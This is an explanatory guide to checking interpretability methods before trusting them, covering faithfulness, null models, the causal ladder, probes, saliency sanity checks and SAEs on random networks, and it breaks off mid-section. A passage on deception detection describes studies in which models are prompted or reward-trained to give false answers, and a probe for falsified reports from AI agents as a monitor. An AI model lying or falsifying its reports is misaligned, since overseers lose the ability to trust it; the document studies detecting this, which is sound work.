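# How to Test an Interpretability Method's Assumptions Before Trusting Its Explanations

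## What explanation methods do and why their output cannot vouch for itself

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. Its tools are explanation methods, which take a trained model and return an account of why or how it produces its outputs. The account may be a coloured sentence, an accuracy figure, a wiring diagram or a paragraph of English. Researchers want such accounts because a model's behaviour doesn't fully reveal how it works. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can give the same answers on every test while one relies on a sound rule and the other on a brittle shortcut. But an explanation is itself the output of a procedure, and it too can look right for the wrong reasons.

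### How a language model processes text

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a vector, a long list of numbers. In the account that *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) gives of current models, this vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each token position carries through the network. The network itself is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a second part called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and both read the residual stream and add something to it. If h is the vector that enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling:

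h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The vector after any layer equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far, so it makes sense to ask what a single component contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. For the current token, each head computes weights for that token and every earlier one, which sum to one. The head then adds a weighted average of the information it reads from those positions to the current token's stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as retrieval, with each head specialised in one kind of information. The MLP then transforms each position separately. The network's activations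 are the numbers it computes at any of these internal points while processing an input.

### What each family of methods returns

Suppose a model reads the film review "The plot was not good" and labels it negative. An input attribution method, such as SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients or saliency maps, gives each token a score for its influence on that label. Gradient-based methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token's vector. The user sees the sentence with "not" in dark red. The scores are about which inputs matter, and Barez and colleagues stress that they don't explain how the model gets from those inputs to its answer.

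An attention map displays the weights of one or more heads as a grid, with the tokens along both sides. Here it might show a heavy link from "good" back to "not". The model computes these weights anyway, so making the map takes little extra computation. The map does not show whether a large weight means a large influence.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a property from the model's activations. To look for negation, for example, the researcher collects activations for a few thousand sentences, labels each sentence as negated or not, trains the probe on most of them and reports its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy means that a classifier can find the information in the activations, but the model may not use it.

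A single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated, which makes it hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to address this problem. An SAE is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a feature, a proposed unit of meaning. The features have no labels, so another language model usually reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a feature description, such as "negated praise". The explanation a user sees therefore depends on both the SAE and the labeling step, and either can go wrong.

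Other methods interfere with the model. Ablation removes or overwrites a part of the model or its input and measures what changes. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. In the example, a researcher would run the model on "The plot was very good", store the output of one attention head, and paste it into the run on the original review. If the label turns positive, that head carried something relevant. Repeating this across many components can yield a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections proposed to carry out the behaviour. Barez and colleagues think this kind of analysis supports stronger claims than any other family of methods, but they warn that a circuit may capture only part of the computation.

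Finally, some explanations are in words. A user can ask the model why it chose "negative", or read the reasoning it wrote before answering. Some newer methods use a language model to translate activations into sentences. Much of the appeal is that people need no training to read an explanation like "The reviewer negates the praise".

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Each of these imagined outputs matches what a reader of the review would have guessed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this quality plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model actually computes. An explanation can have either without the other. In their example, a model makes decisions and a second component, trained on justifications written by humans, writes a justification for each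 one. The second component learns to produce text that sounds like a human justification, but nothing in its training ties that text to the first model's computation. Readers are less likely to question an unfaithful explanation when it is plausible, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this combination may be the worst case, since faithfulness can have legal consequences.

Faithfulness can't be measured directly, because nobody can observe the model's decision process in a form that could be compared with an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results. A more basic obstacle is that a faithful explanation has to depend on the computation, so that the method would have returned something else if the model had worked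 differently. A single output contains no information about this, so the user has to run the method on something else as well.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used the standard tools of brain research to study the processor from an early Atari games console, which engineers understand completely. In a simulation of its 3,510 transistors, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors made no difference, and another 1,560 were necessary for all three games. Some transistors were needed for only one game. The usual logic of such experiments would lead a researcher to conclude, wrongly, that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong has the function of running Donkey Kong.

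The evidence that certain transistors are specific to one game is causal, and because the chip is deterministic, anyone who repeats the experiment will get the same result. The conclusion is still false, because the transistors implement simple functions such as adding binary digits and have no special connection with any game. Jonas and Kording could call the finding "grossly misleading" because they already knew how the chip works. Nobody could have detected the error from the results for the three games alone. Testing a fourth game might have exposed it, since Jonas and Kording doubt that the pattern would carry over.

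### The salmon in the scanner

Neuroscience had already had a similar, more famous embarrassment. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygenation across the brain, which the software divides into small cubes called voxels. Analysts typically test whether the signal in each voxel differs between a task and rest. Bennett, Baird and colleagues ran this analysis on a dead fish in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009).

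According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, the team was preparing a study of people and wanted to test the scanner on something with more varied tissue than the usual balloon of mineral oil. They tried a pumpkin and a Cornish game hen before settling on a whole salmon from a grocery store. They ran the full experiment on the salmon, showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. The data went unused until a team member needed an example of improper analysis for a seminar.

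With a threshold common at the time (p < 0.001 for each voxel, in clusters of at least three), 16 of the 8,064 voxels searched were significantly more active during the photographs, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. The number of tests explains most of this result. Applying a one-in-a-thousand threshold 8,064 times to pure noise should produce about eight false alarms, and if the voxels were independent, the chance of seeing none would be roughly one in three thousand. But neighbouring voxels fluctuate together, which helps noise form clusters that look like anatomy. When Bennett and colleagues applied two standard corrections for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even with the permitted error rate loosened to 25%.

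Every major software package included the corrections, but many researchers did not use them. In the full version of their 2009 poster, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant articles published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used one, compared with 9 of 42 posters at a conference session.

Statistical practice in fMRI did improve. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) found uncorrected statistics in 17 of 388 papers from 2017, or about 4%. Earlier surveys, which covered different sets of journals between 2007 and 2012, had found shares of 41%, 19% and 6%, so the size of the fall depends on which survey is used as the baseline. The fish study probably contributed to the improvement, but these counts cannot separate its influence from everything else that changed.

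In the dead salmon study, the scanner worked but one step in the analysis was at fault. The same data, properly analysed, gave the right answer. People often cite the study as if it had discredited brain scanning. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) traces this misreading to the study's only figure, which shows the coloured clusters before correction. The corrected result, which has no clusters, appears only in the text.

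Correction did not end the problem, because corrections also rest on assumptions. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, took scans of people at rest and ran about three million analyses as though the people had been doing a task. The popular methods for judging whole clusters of voxels should have produced false positives 5% of the time but exceeded that rate, mainly because they assumed the wrong shape for the way noise correlates across space. A response, *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, narrowed the fault to analyses that use a lenient threshold for forming clusters. That qualification is fair, but it may still leave many studies affected. Of the 270 papers in Yeung's survey that judged whole clusters, 142 used a threshold more lenient than the recommended one or did not report it.

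### Null models and controls

The salmon served as a null model, a system that lacks the thing under study, so a sound method should find nothing in it. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* describes the general approach, which is to preserve some of the original's structure and randomise the rest, and warns that the comparison is only as useful as the null model's resemblance to the original. A salmon has tissue and produces realistic scanner noise, so it was a harder test to pass than a balloon of oil would have been. For a neural network, the usual null model is the same architecture with random weights, which keeps the layers and inputs but discards everything the network learned.

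A negative control is any comparison in which the correct result is to find nothing. One can use a null model, or keep the real system and test for an effect that cannot exist. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, give an example from epidemiology in which someone studying whether air pollution kills checks for an "effect" on deaths the day before the exposure. If there is one, something other than pollution is producing the association.

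A positive control is a case with a known answer that a sound method should recover. When biologists screen for compounds that stop bacteria forming a protective film, they also treat some samples with an antibiotic that they know stops it completely. If the film grows in those samples, they distrust the whole plate. The Atari chip is a positive control for brain research, and the methods that Jonas and Kording tried on it mostly failed. Both kinds of control are necessary because a method that never produces a finding passes every negative control, and one that produces a finding for every input will usually pass a positive control.

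Hunter and colleagues complain that scientists use these terms loosely. Some papers call a group receiving ordinary medical care a negative control, though ordinary care may well have an effect and a negative control, strictly defined, must have none.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar problem in neural networks, where several families of methods have returned plausible explanations for random networks. It uses the term "dead salmon" only for a full analysis that still returns an explanation when run on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The parallel is limited because a textbook correction removed Bennett's false positives, but it would not resolve the harder cases in networks. In those cases, the effects are far too large to be chance yet also appear in a randomised network, and sometimes several incompatible explanations fit the same evidence.

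Morcos and Leavitt called for this sort of discipline in 2020, before the current methods existed. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, they objected that the field relied on intuition and attractive pictures. Researchers too rarely verified that a method reflects meaningful properties of the model, or that the examples shown represent the general phenomenon. They advised being more sceptical of a result the more intuitive it feels. They also showed how to make a vague claim testable in steps. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" rules nothing out, because "foundation" is undefined. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable but weak, because they might exist and do nothing. A better prediction is that ablating them lowers test accuracy. The strongest version predicts that, on inputs containing the feature, the loss in accuracy will be proportional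 to each ablated neuron's selectivity, and compares this with a rival prediction that ablating directions spread across many neurons will do more damage.

A user who wants to rely on an explanation can start by writing down the exact claim and the assumptions it needs. The next steps are to run the method on a randomised copy of the model, and then to shuffle the labels or perturb the inputs. Learned features and their descriptions need a separate test. The user then ablates the part of the model named in the explanation to see whether the behaviour depends on it, repeats the analysis, and looks for rival explanations that fit equally well. The remaining steps are to try the method on a case with a known answer, compare its results with what the same effort achieves without it, and test any verbal explanation against the model's behaviour. On a large deployed model, some of these checks take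 a lot of resources or are impossible, and claims made without them must be correspondingly narrower.

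## Writing down the claim and the assumptions it needs

Suppose a researcher reports that one layer of a chatbot "handles refusal" of harmful requests. This could mean that the layer's activations differ when the model refuses, that changing them makes the model refuse, or that a particular harmful answer would not have appeared if they had been different. These claims need different evidence, and until the researcher picks one, nobody can say what result would count against it.

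### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into a hierarchy, often called the causal ladder. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, or, as *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) puts it, seeing, doing and imagining. "What can a doctor infer about a disease from a symptom?" is a question about association, and "Will aspirin cure a headache?" is about an intervention. A counterfactual question is about how a past event would have gone if someone had acted differently. Evidence from one rung does not by itself justify a claim on a higher one.

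In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to interpretability and use refusal as their main example. Let h be the activations at the chosen layer, and let y indicate whether the model refuses.

**Association.** The researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refuses, and checks whether h helps to predict y:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

If it does, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from this layer. That doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else about the request, such as violent vocabulary, that affects both these activations and the refusal.

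**Intervention.** Now the researcher overwrites h with a chosen value h̃, lets the rest of the network run, and compares refusal rates:

p(y | do(h := h̃)) compared with p(y)

The "do" marks a value that the researcher set rather than one the model computed. A difference supports the claim that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. Other parts of the network may have the same effect, so the difference doesn't show that this is *the* refusal mechanism. It also doesn't show that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

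A **counterfactual** claim is about a single run. For example, after a user jailbreaks the model with a prompt x₀, a researcher may want to know which change to the activations would have made the model refuse. Extending the answer to other prompts requires further assumptions about how the model works.

It is debatable whether interpretability researchers can reach the counterfactual rung. Pearl's procedure has three steps: infer the unrecorded factors that shaped the original event, change the variable of interest, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the middle step, so most "counterfactual" claims in the field are really interventional. But *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) treats a multi-layer perceptron as a deterministic causal model whose equations are all known, and poses counterfactual questions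 about single inputs directly. The same reasoning should apply to a language model if the user also fixes any random sampling. The prompt and the weights then determine everything, so there are no unrecorded factors to infer, and rerunning x₀ with one vector overwritten answers the counterfactual question about that vector. A claim about a concept is harder to test. "It would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" doesn't specify which activations to change or what values to give them, and different choices may give different answers.

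Interventions can also mislead in ways the ladder doesn't capture. If two attention heads are each enough to produce a refusal, removing only one changes nothing, and the researcher may conclude that neither matters. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that researchers will systematically miss such duplicated causes. A part can also matter without doing the job the researcher has in mind, like the Atari transistors that only Donkey Kong needed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives another example from zebra finches. Silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits further downstream, so its effect didn't reliably show what the region itself does. The paper therefore separates causal relevance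 (changing this part changes the behaviour) from causal role (this part performs this operation). A claim about role has to predict which downstream quantities will change and which will not.

### How often the wording outruns the evidence

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how researchers word their findings. They took 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, published between 2021 and 2026. They scored each claim twice, once for the rung the method could reach and once for the rung the wording implied. For instance, they counted probing as association and patching as intervention. They counted "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual language.

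Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% used wording from a higher rung than the method supported. Most of these were one rung too high, typically a patching result described as "the circuit", but 12.4% of all claims were two rungs too high. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of overstatement, at 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, at 35%. The rate was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't seem to explain the problem.

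The figure is uncertain, however. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the original coding under human oversight, and the human-led checks against the original papers covered only 43 of the claims. When the same model recoded the claims through an automated pipeline with a fixed prompt, the rate was 41.9%. Across all the models that coded the claims this way, it ranged from 34% to 66%. The coding rules were also strict. "May encode" counted the same as "encodes", and a paper with "the circuit" in its abstract got no credit for a later caveat that there might be others. Excusing claims that were too strong only because of such conventional phrases lowers the original rate to 47%.

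Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their result as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. By their rules, one of the papers they used to calibrate the coding overstated its results, yet several groups had independently replicated those results. The study is better evidence that the verbs used in the field to describe findings have no settled meaning. Even Joshi and colleagues use "encodes" inconsistently. Their coding rules treat it as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist at the end of their paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. A user who sees the word in someone else's paper should look at the experiment to find out what it can mean.

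### Validation is not identification

Matching the claim to the right rung is necessary but may not be enough, because several explanations on the same rung can fit the evidence equally well. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by looking or weighing, however carefully, but a magnet separates them. An explanation is identifiable when the available evidence singles it out, which depends on which tests the researcher can run and what the researcher is willing to assume.

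Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, argue that interpretability papers regularly skip this step. They distinguish validation, which is reporting what happened when researchers tested an explanation, from identification, which is explaining why that result supports this mechanism and no other. Their main example is a well-known study of how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The researchers patched attention heads and proposed a circuit that supplies the answer "Mary". The change in the model's preference between the two names is a validation result. To conclude that this circuit causes the behaviour, one must also assume that it includes every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate normally dormant parallel pathways, and that the preference between two names is a fair measure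 of the behaviour. Lin and Liu found none of these assumptions stated in the GPT-2 study, and later work raised the concern about parallel pathways.

Their audit covered ten prominent papers on circuits, SAEs, probing and related methods. None had a section stating its identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two questions, and three more did so in part. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept the questions separate. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts can't be generalized to the field.

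Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 papers in a second audit, which used two coders, contained a dedicated assumptions section. But the coders saw only each paper's abstract, title, venue, year and type of method, so they could not have found such a section if there was one. The audit can show only that the abstracts don't mention one. Lin and Liu criticise other papers for claiming more than their methods support, and their own headline wording does the same, although they disclose the limitation.

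The case for disclosure does not rest on these counts. A causal conclusion always depends on assumptions, and readers can't assess assumptions that they haven't seen. Lin and Liu borrow their remedy from econometrics, where authors routinely state the conditions under which their data would reveal a cause. They ask authors to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
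2. If it is causal, name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is violated, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what would be left of the conclusions if the key assumptions failed.

Another position paper, *Position* (2026), discusses machine learning in science and proposes a similar "mechanism card", which would also record the explanations that the evidence has not ruled out. One objection to all such schemes is that authors will fill them with boilerplate. Lin and Liu accept this risk and suggest that reviewers learn to recognise boilerplate. The fourth requirement is probably the best protection, because it is hard to name a damaging result without thinking about the experiment.

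### The main assumption behind each method

The table below gives one central assumption for each common method and an observation that would refute that assumption. These assumptions underlie the claims people usually make with the methods, and more modest claims need fewer of them. For example, the claim that a property is decodable doesn't require the model to use that property.

Causal mapping, which researchers usually call causal abstraction, starts with a simple program that might describe how the model does a task. The researcher searches for directions in the activations that behave like the program's variables, then swaps the values along those directions between inputs and checks whether the outputs change as the program predicts.

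For input attribution, the trouble starts with the word "important". Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define several senses in which a feature can be *un*important, and show that methods target different ones. Take the word "not" in a film review. It might be unimportant because the model's output is the same whatever replaces it, because its presence has no statistical relation to the rating, because predictions are just as accurate without it, or because changing it has no causal effect on the rating. Gradient methods address a narrow version of the first sense. If f is the output and xⱼ the token's vector, a score of zero means

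∂f/∂xⱼ = 0 at this input.

If the output never depends on the token, the gradient is zero everywhere, but a zero gradient at one point doesn't show that the output never depends on the token. Where the model's output has levelled off, a tiny change to the token may have no effect even though deleting it changes the output a great deal.

| Method | Main assumption | Observation that would refute it |
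|---|---|---|
| Attention map | A token with a large weight has a large influence on the output | Very different weights leave the output unchanged |
| Probe | The probe reads the named property, not something that accompanied it in the training data | The score falls to chance or below on examples where the two come apart |
| Input attribution | A token's score predicts what replacing the token would do | Replacing a token with a near-zero score changes the answer |
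| SAE | The features are the model's own units, not one of many workable ways to divide up its activations | An SAE of another size, or from another training run, divides the same activations differently |
| Activation patching | The effect depends on the information copied and takes the route it would take normally | A patch from a prompt without that information changes the output just as much |
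| Causal mapping | The search found structure that the model already had | The same search finds an equally good match in a randomised model |
| Written explanation | The text names what actually led to the answer | A planted hint changes the answer and the explanation leaves it out |

Refuting an assumption removes the support for a claim, but the claim may still be true. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, makes this a rule for studies of self-explanation. When a result fails its control, researchers may conclude only that the claim is "not established", because the model may use the information by a route that nobody tested. For example, an explanation that omits the planted hint is wrong about the cause of the answer, but the omission doesn't show whether the hint influenced the computation that produced the explanation.

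### From a loose claim to a testable one

Suppose someone trains a probe on a chatbot's activations and claims that "the model encodes deception here". Each part of that claim needs to be more precise.

"Deception" is the hardest part because deceiving someone normally involves an intention. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. It is more practical to claim something narrower. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ask a model each factual question five times as an ordinary assistant and discard any question it doesn't answer correctly. They then instruct it to play a character who believes otherwise, such as a flat-earther. If it now gives a false answer, it has contradicted its default answer, which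 researchers can establish without knowing its intentions.

The claim needs a more specific verb than "encodes", one that makes clear how strong the claim is. For example, a probe can support the claim that a feature "is linearly decodable". The claim should also replace "here" with a specific model, layer and token position.

The next step is to list the assumptions the claim needs. For a probe, the main worry is that the false answers in the training data share some feature besides being false. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show how serious this problem can be. A prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations might be detecting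 either one.

Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a model trained by reward to play the game, the probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still readable from them, though a user who saw only the first score could easily have concluded that the model was hiding it. The comparison doesn't show much else, because the second probe had about twice as many training examples and the prompt stated the secret value outright.

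The probes that von Klinski and colleagues took from earlier work had a similar weakness. Most scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when false answers came with the character's prompt and true answers came with a neutral one, so the prompt alone revealed the label. When both kinds of answer came with the character's prompt, one probe dropped from 0.90 to 0.33. The test should therefore use the same prompt for true and false answers.

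The claim might now read:

> In Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe can detect whether an answer contradicts what the model says by default, using the activations at the end of the answer at a layer chosen on separate data. A probe trained on ten characters will catch at least 80% of the false answers given by five other characters and flag at most 1% of their true answers. Each character gives both true and false answers under the same prompt.

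The pass mark includes a false-alarm rate because a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when false alarms are kept low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports from AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With its threshold set to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the cases, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. How strict the mark should be depends on the use. If a monitor reads 100,000 answers and 100 of them are false, a probe that just meets the mark above will catch 80 and wrongly flag about 1,000. That may be fine for choosing which answers to check more closely, but it would be useless as grounds for an accusation.

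The pass mark also has to suit the amount of data. The dataset that von Klinski and colleagues built has about 100 questions per character, so five characters supply about 500 true answers, and a 1% limit allows five false alarms. With so few, luck could easily decide whether the probe passes, so a test this strict needs several thousand true answers.

A user who wants to say that the model *uses* this information needs a second claim with its own test, for example that adding the probe's direction to the activations will change the rate of false answers by at least 20 percentage points. The first result can't establish the second claim. In one of Jayabahu's models, of two probes, the one that read the truth better had less effect on the model's output. The second test also needs a stricter control than a random direction. In the strongest case that Eftekharizadeh tested, a direction fitted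 to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the real direction's effect. A random direction of matching geometry had a smaller effect, so it would not have shown how much of the real direction's effect could be reproduced without correct labels.

All of this has to be in writing before anyone looks at the test data. Eftekharizadeh built each method on one portion of the data, fixed the remaining choices on another, and analysed the test portion once. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) fixed a decision margin of 0.05 and its controls before computing any of the directions it compared. Committing the plan to version control gives it a date that others can check. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) did this for every threshold and prediction, then listed which ones had failed. It had named in advance seven results that would refute a group of predictions, and two of them occurred.

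If no threshold is set in advance, a researcher whose probe catches 60% of false answers can decide afterward that 60% is a good result. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) makes this argument for numerical thresholds generally, and reports that three of the project's most useful findings, including its main hypothesis, came from failures that the thresholds had made impossible to explain away.

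## Comparing with a randomised model

Suppose a user's probe predicts the sentiment of film reviews from a language model's activations with 84% accuracy. Before concluding that the model has learned about sentiment, the user can train another probe on the usual null model, a copy of the network with random weights. If that probe also reaches 84%, the accuracy is not evidence that training taught the model anything about sentiment.

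The check has four steps:

1. Fix the procedure in advance, including the data, the layer, the settings and the score.
2. Copy the model and replace its weights with random ones.
3. Rerun the whole method on the copy, which means training a new probe or SAE and generating new feature descriptions. An SAE carried over from the original would probably do badly on the copy just because the activations are unfamiliar, and the method would appear to pass.
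4. Compare the results, then repeat with more random copies, because any single one may be unusual.

To pass, a probe or an SAE should score clearly lower on the randomised copy than on the trained model. A coloured map of an input has no score, so the user checks that the maps from the two models differ.

### Saliency maps of random networks

The best-known version of the check comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that colour the pixels of a picture by their influence on an image classifier's label. They randomised Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, in 17 stages from the output end back to the input, and drew new maps at each stage. They also randomised one layer at a time, and repeated the experiments on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

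The plain gradient changed as the learned weights were replaced with random ones, and so did GradCAM, a coarser map computed from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation also works backwards from the label's score, but it discards negative values on the way, and its maps stayed much the same even when the whole network was random. Anyone debugging a model with such a map would see roughly the same picture whatever the fault was.

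Integrated gradients and a simpler relative, gradient times input, gave mixed results. For a photograph of a junco, their maps still showed the bird's outline after several stages of randomisation. Ranking the pixels by the absolute size of their scores also gave similar orders before and after randomisation. When the ranking included the scores' signs, however, the correlation between the two orders fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

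A linear model, f(x) = w·x, shows how this can happen. Its gradient is w, so random weights produce white noise. Gradient times input is wⱼxⱼ at each pixel j, so random weights produce a speckled copy of the photograph, and a viewer can still see a bird if the photograph contains one.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The shuffled labels had no relation to the images, so the network did no better than guessing on new ones. Yet for a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label. They give the hypothetical example of an explanation of CT scans that stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random. Such an explanation never explained the relation between scan and diagnosis. This test requires training the model again, which is impractical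 for most language models. Shuffling only a probe's labels takes much less computation.

Finally, they compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no trained model, but its output looked strikingly like some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. The edges often coincided with the object in the label, so a viewer could easily mistake them for an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues traced part of the resemblance to the architecture. In a network with a single convolutional filter, the gradient at a pixel depends on the filter and on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform patch and changes at a boundary, so edges show up even when the filter is random.

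### Why the check should not rank methods

Researchers began to use the check to rank methods, scoring a method higher the more its maps changed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can reward the wrong methods. It compared the ranking with the results of an occlusion test, which blurs the highest-scoring patches of an image and measures how far the network's confidence falls. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, did poorly on randomisation but clearly beat the gradient methods on occlusion.

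One reason is noise. A common measure of how alike two maps are, the structural similarity index (SSIM), contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated speckle have a covariance near zero, so their similarity is close to zero too. A "method" that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks are themselves noisy, which flatters them.

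The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. The network is then g(φ(x)), where the lower layers φ are still trained and the upper layers g are random. If φ does not respond to a patch of grass, the grass cannot affect the output whatever g does, and a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of inputs to a neuron is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, a formula derived by Binder and colleagues gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one under random weights.

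Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its outputs barely changed, so a faithful explanation should barely have changed either. A language model's residual stream works the same way, so randomising one of the model's layers may also have little effect on its outputs.

Several of these critics had helped invent LRP, one of the methods they defend, and they concede that occlusion has its own weakness because it feeds the network unnatural images. But their argument about noise is mathematical and doesn't depend on the occlusion results. Binder and colleagues still accept the original idea that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does, but they recommend using the check only as a yes/no test.

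The test's result can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the test on these images. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results also depend on how the experimenter draws the random weights.

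Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. Their smoothed version adds slight noise to the input 50 times, averages the resulting maps, and compares the averages. This removes much of the advantage that noisy methods enjoy. Their entropy-based version avoids comparing maps altogether. It computes

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

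where e is the map from the trained network, ê is the map from a fully random one, and ξ is the entropy of the histogram of scores in a map. A positive q means that the map became more disordered when the network lost what it had learned.

Smoothing only modestly narrowed the largest gap in SSIM between methods, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The entropy version changed the ranking more, and put guided backpropagation above the plain gradient. It also ranked a map of pure noise lower than the original test did, although in some settings a real method still ranked below the noise. Hedström and colleagues then scored the reliability of all three tests in 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods. At least one of the two repairs beat the original in every combination, but each repair did so in only 12, and no test scored above 0.74 out of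 1.

Practice has changed, though perhaps not enough. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the layer-by-layer test but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objection. It relies partly on rank correlation instead, but Hedström and colleagues point out that random noise can also lower rank correlation.

Every method that Hedström and colleagues tested, including guided backpropagation, produced explanations that changed to some extent under randomisation, so all of them pass the yes/no version of the test. A pass is therefore weak evidence, because it rules out little beyond methods that ignore the model entirely. A user who runs this check should randomise all the weights, keep the signs of the scores, and use other criteria to choose between the methods that pass, such as whether ablating the highest-scoring inputs changes the answer.

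### Interpretable features in random language models

For SAEs on language models, the check gave an awkward result. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. Their paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random model:

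- one in which they redrew every weight matrix from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix;
- one in which they did the same but kept the trained token vectors and the matrix that produces the final output;
- the model as it was before its first training step.

One negative control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

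They sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B described each feature based on passages where the feature was active. It then read further passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marks showed where the feature was active. The score is an AUROC, so 0.5 is chance.

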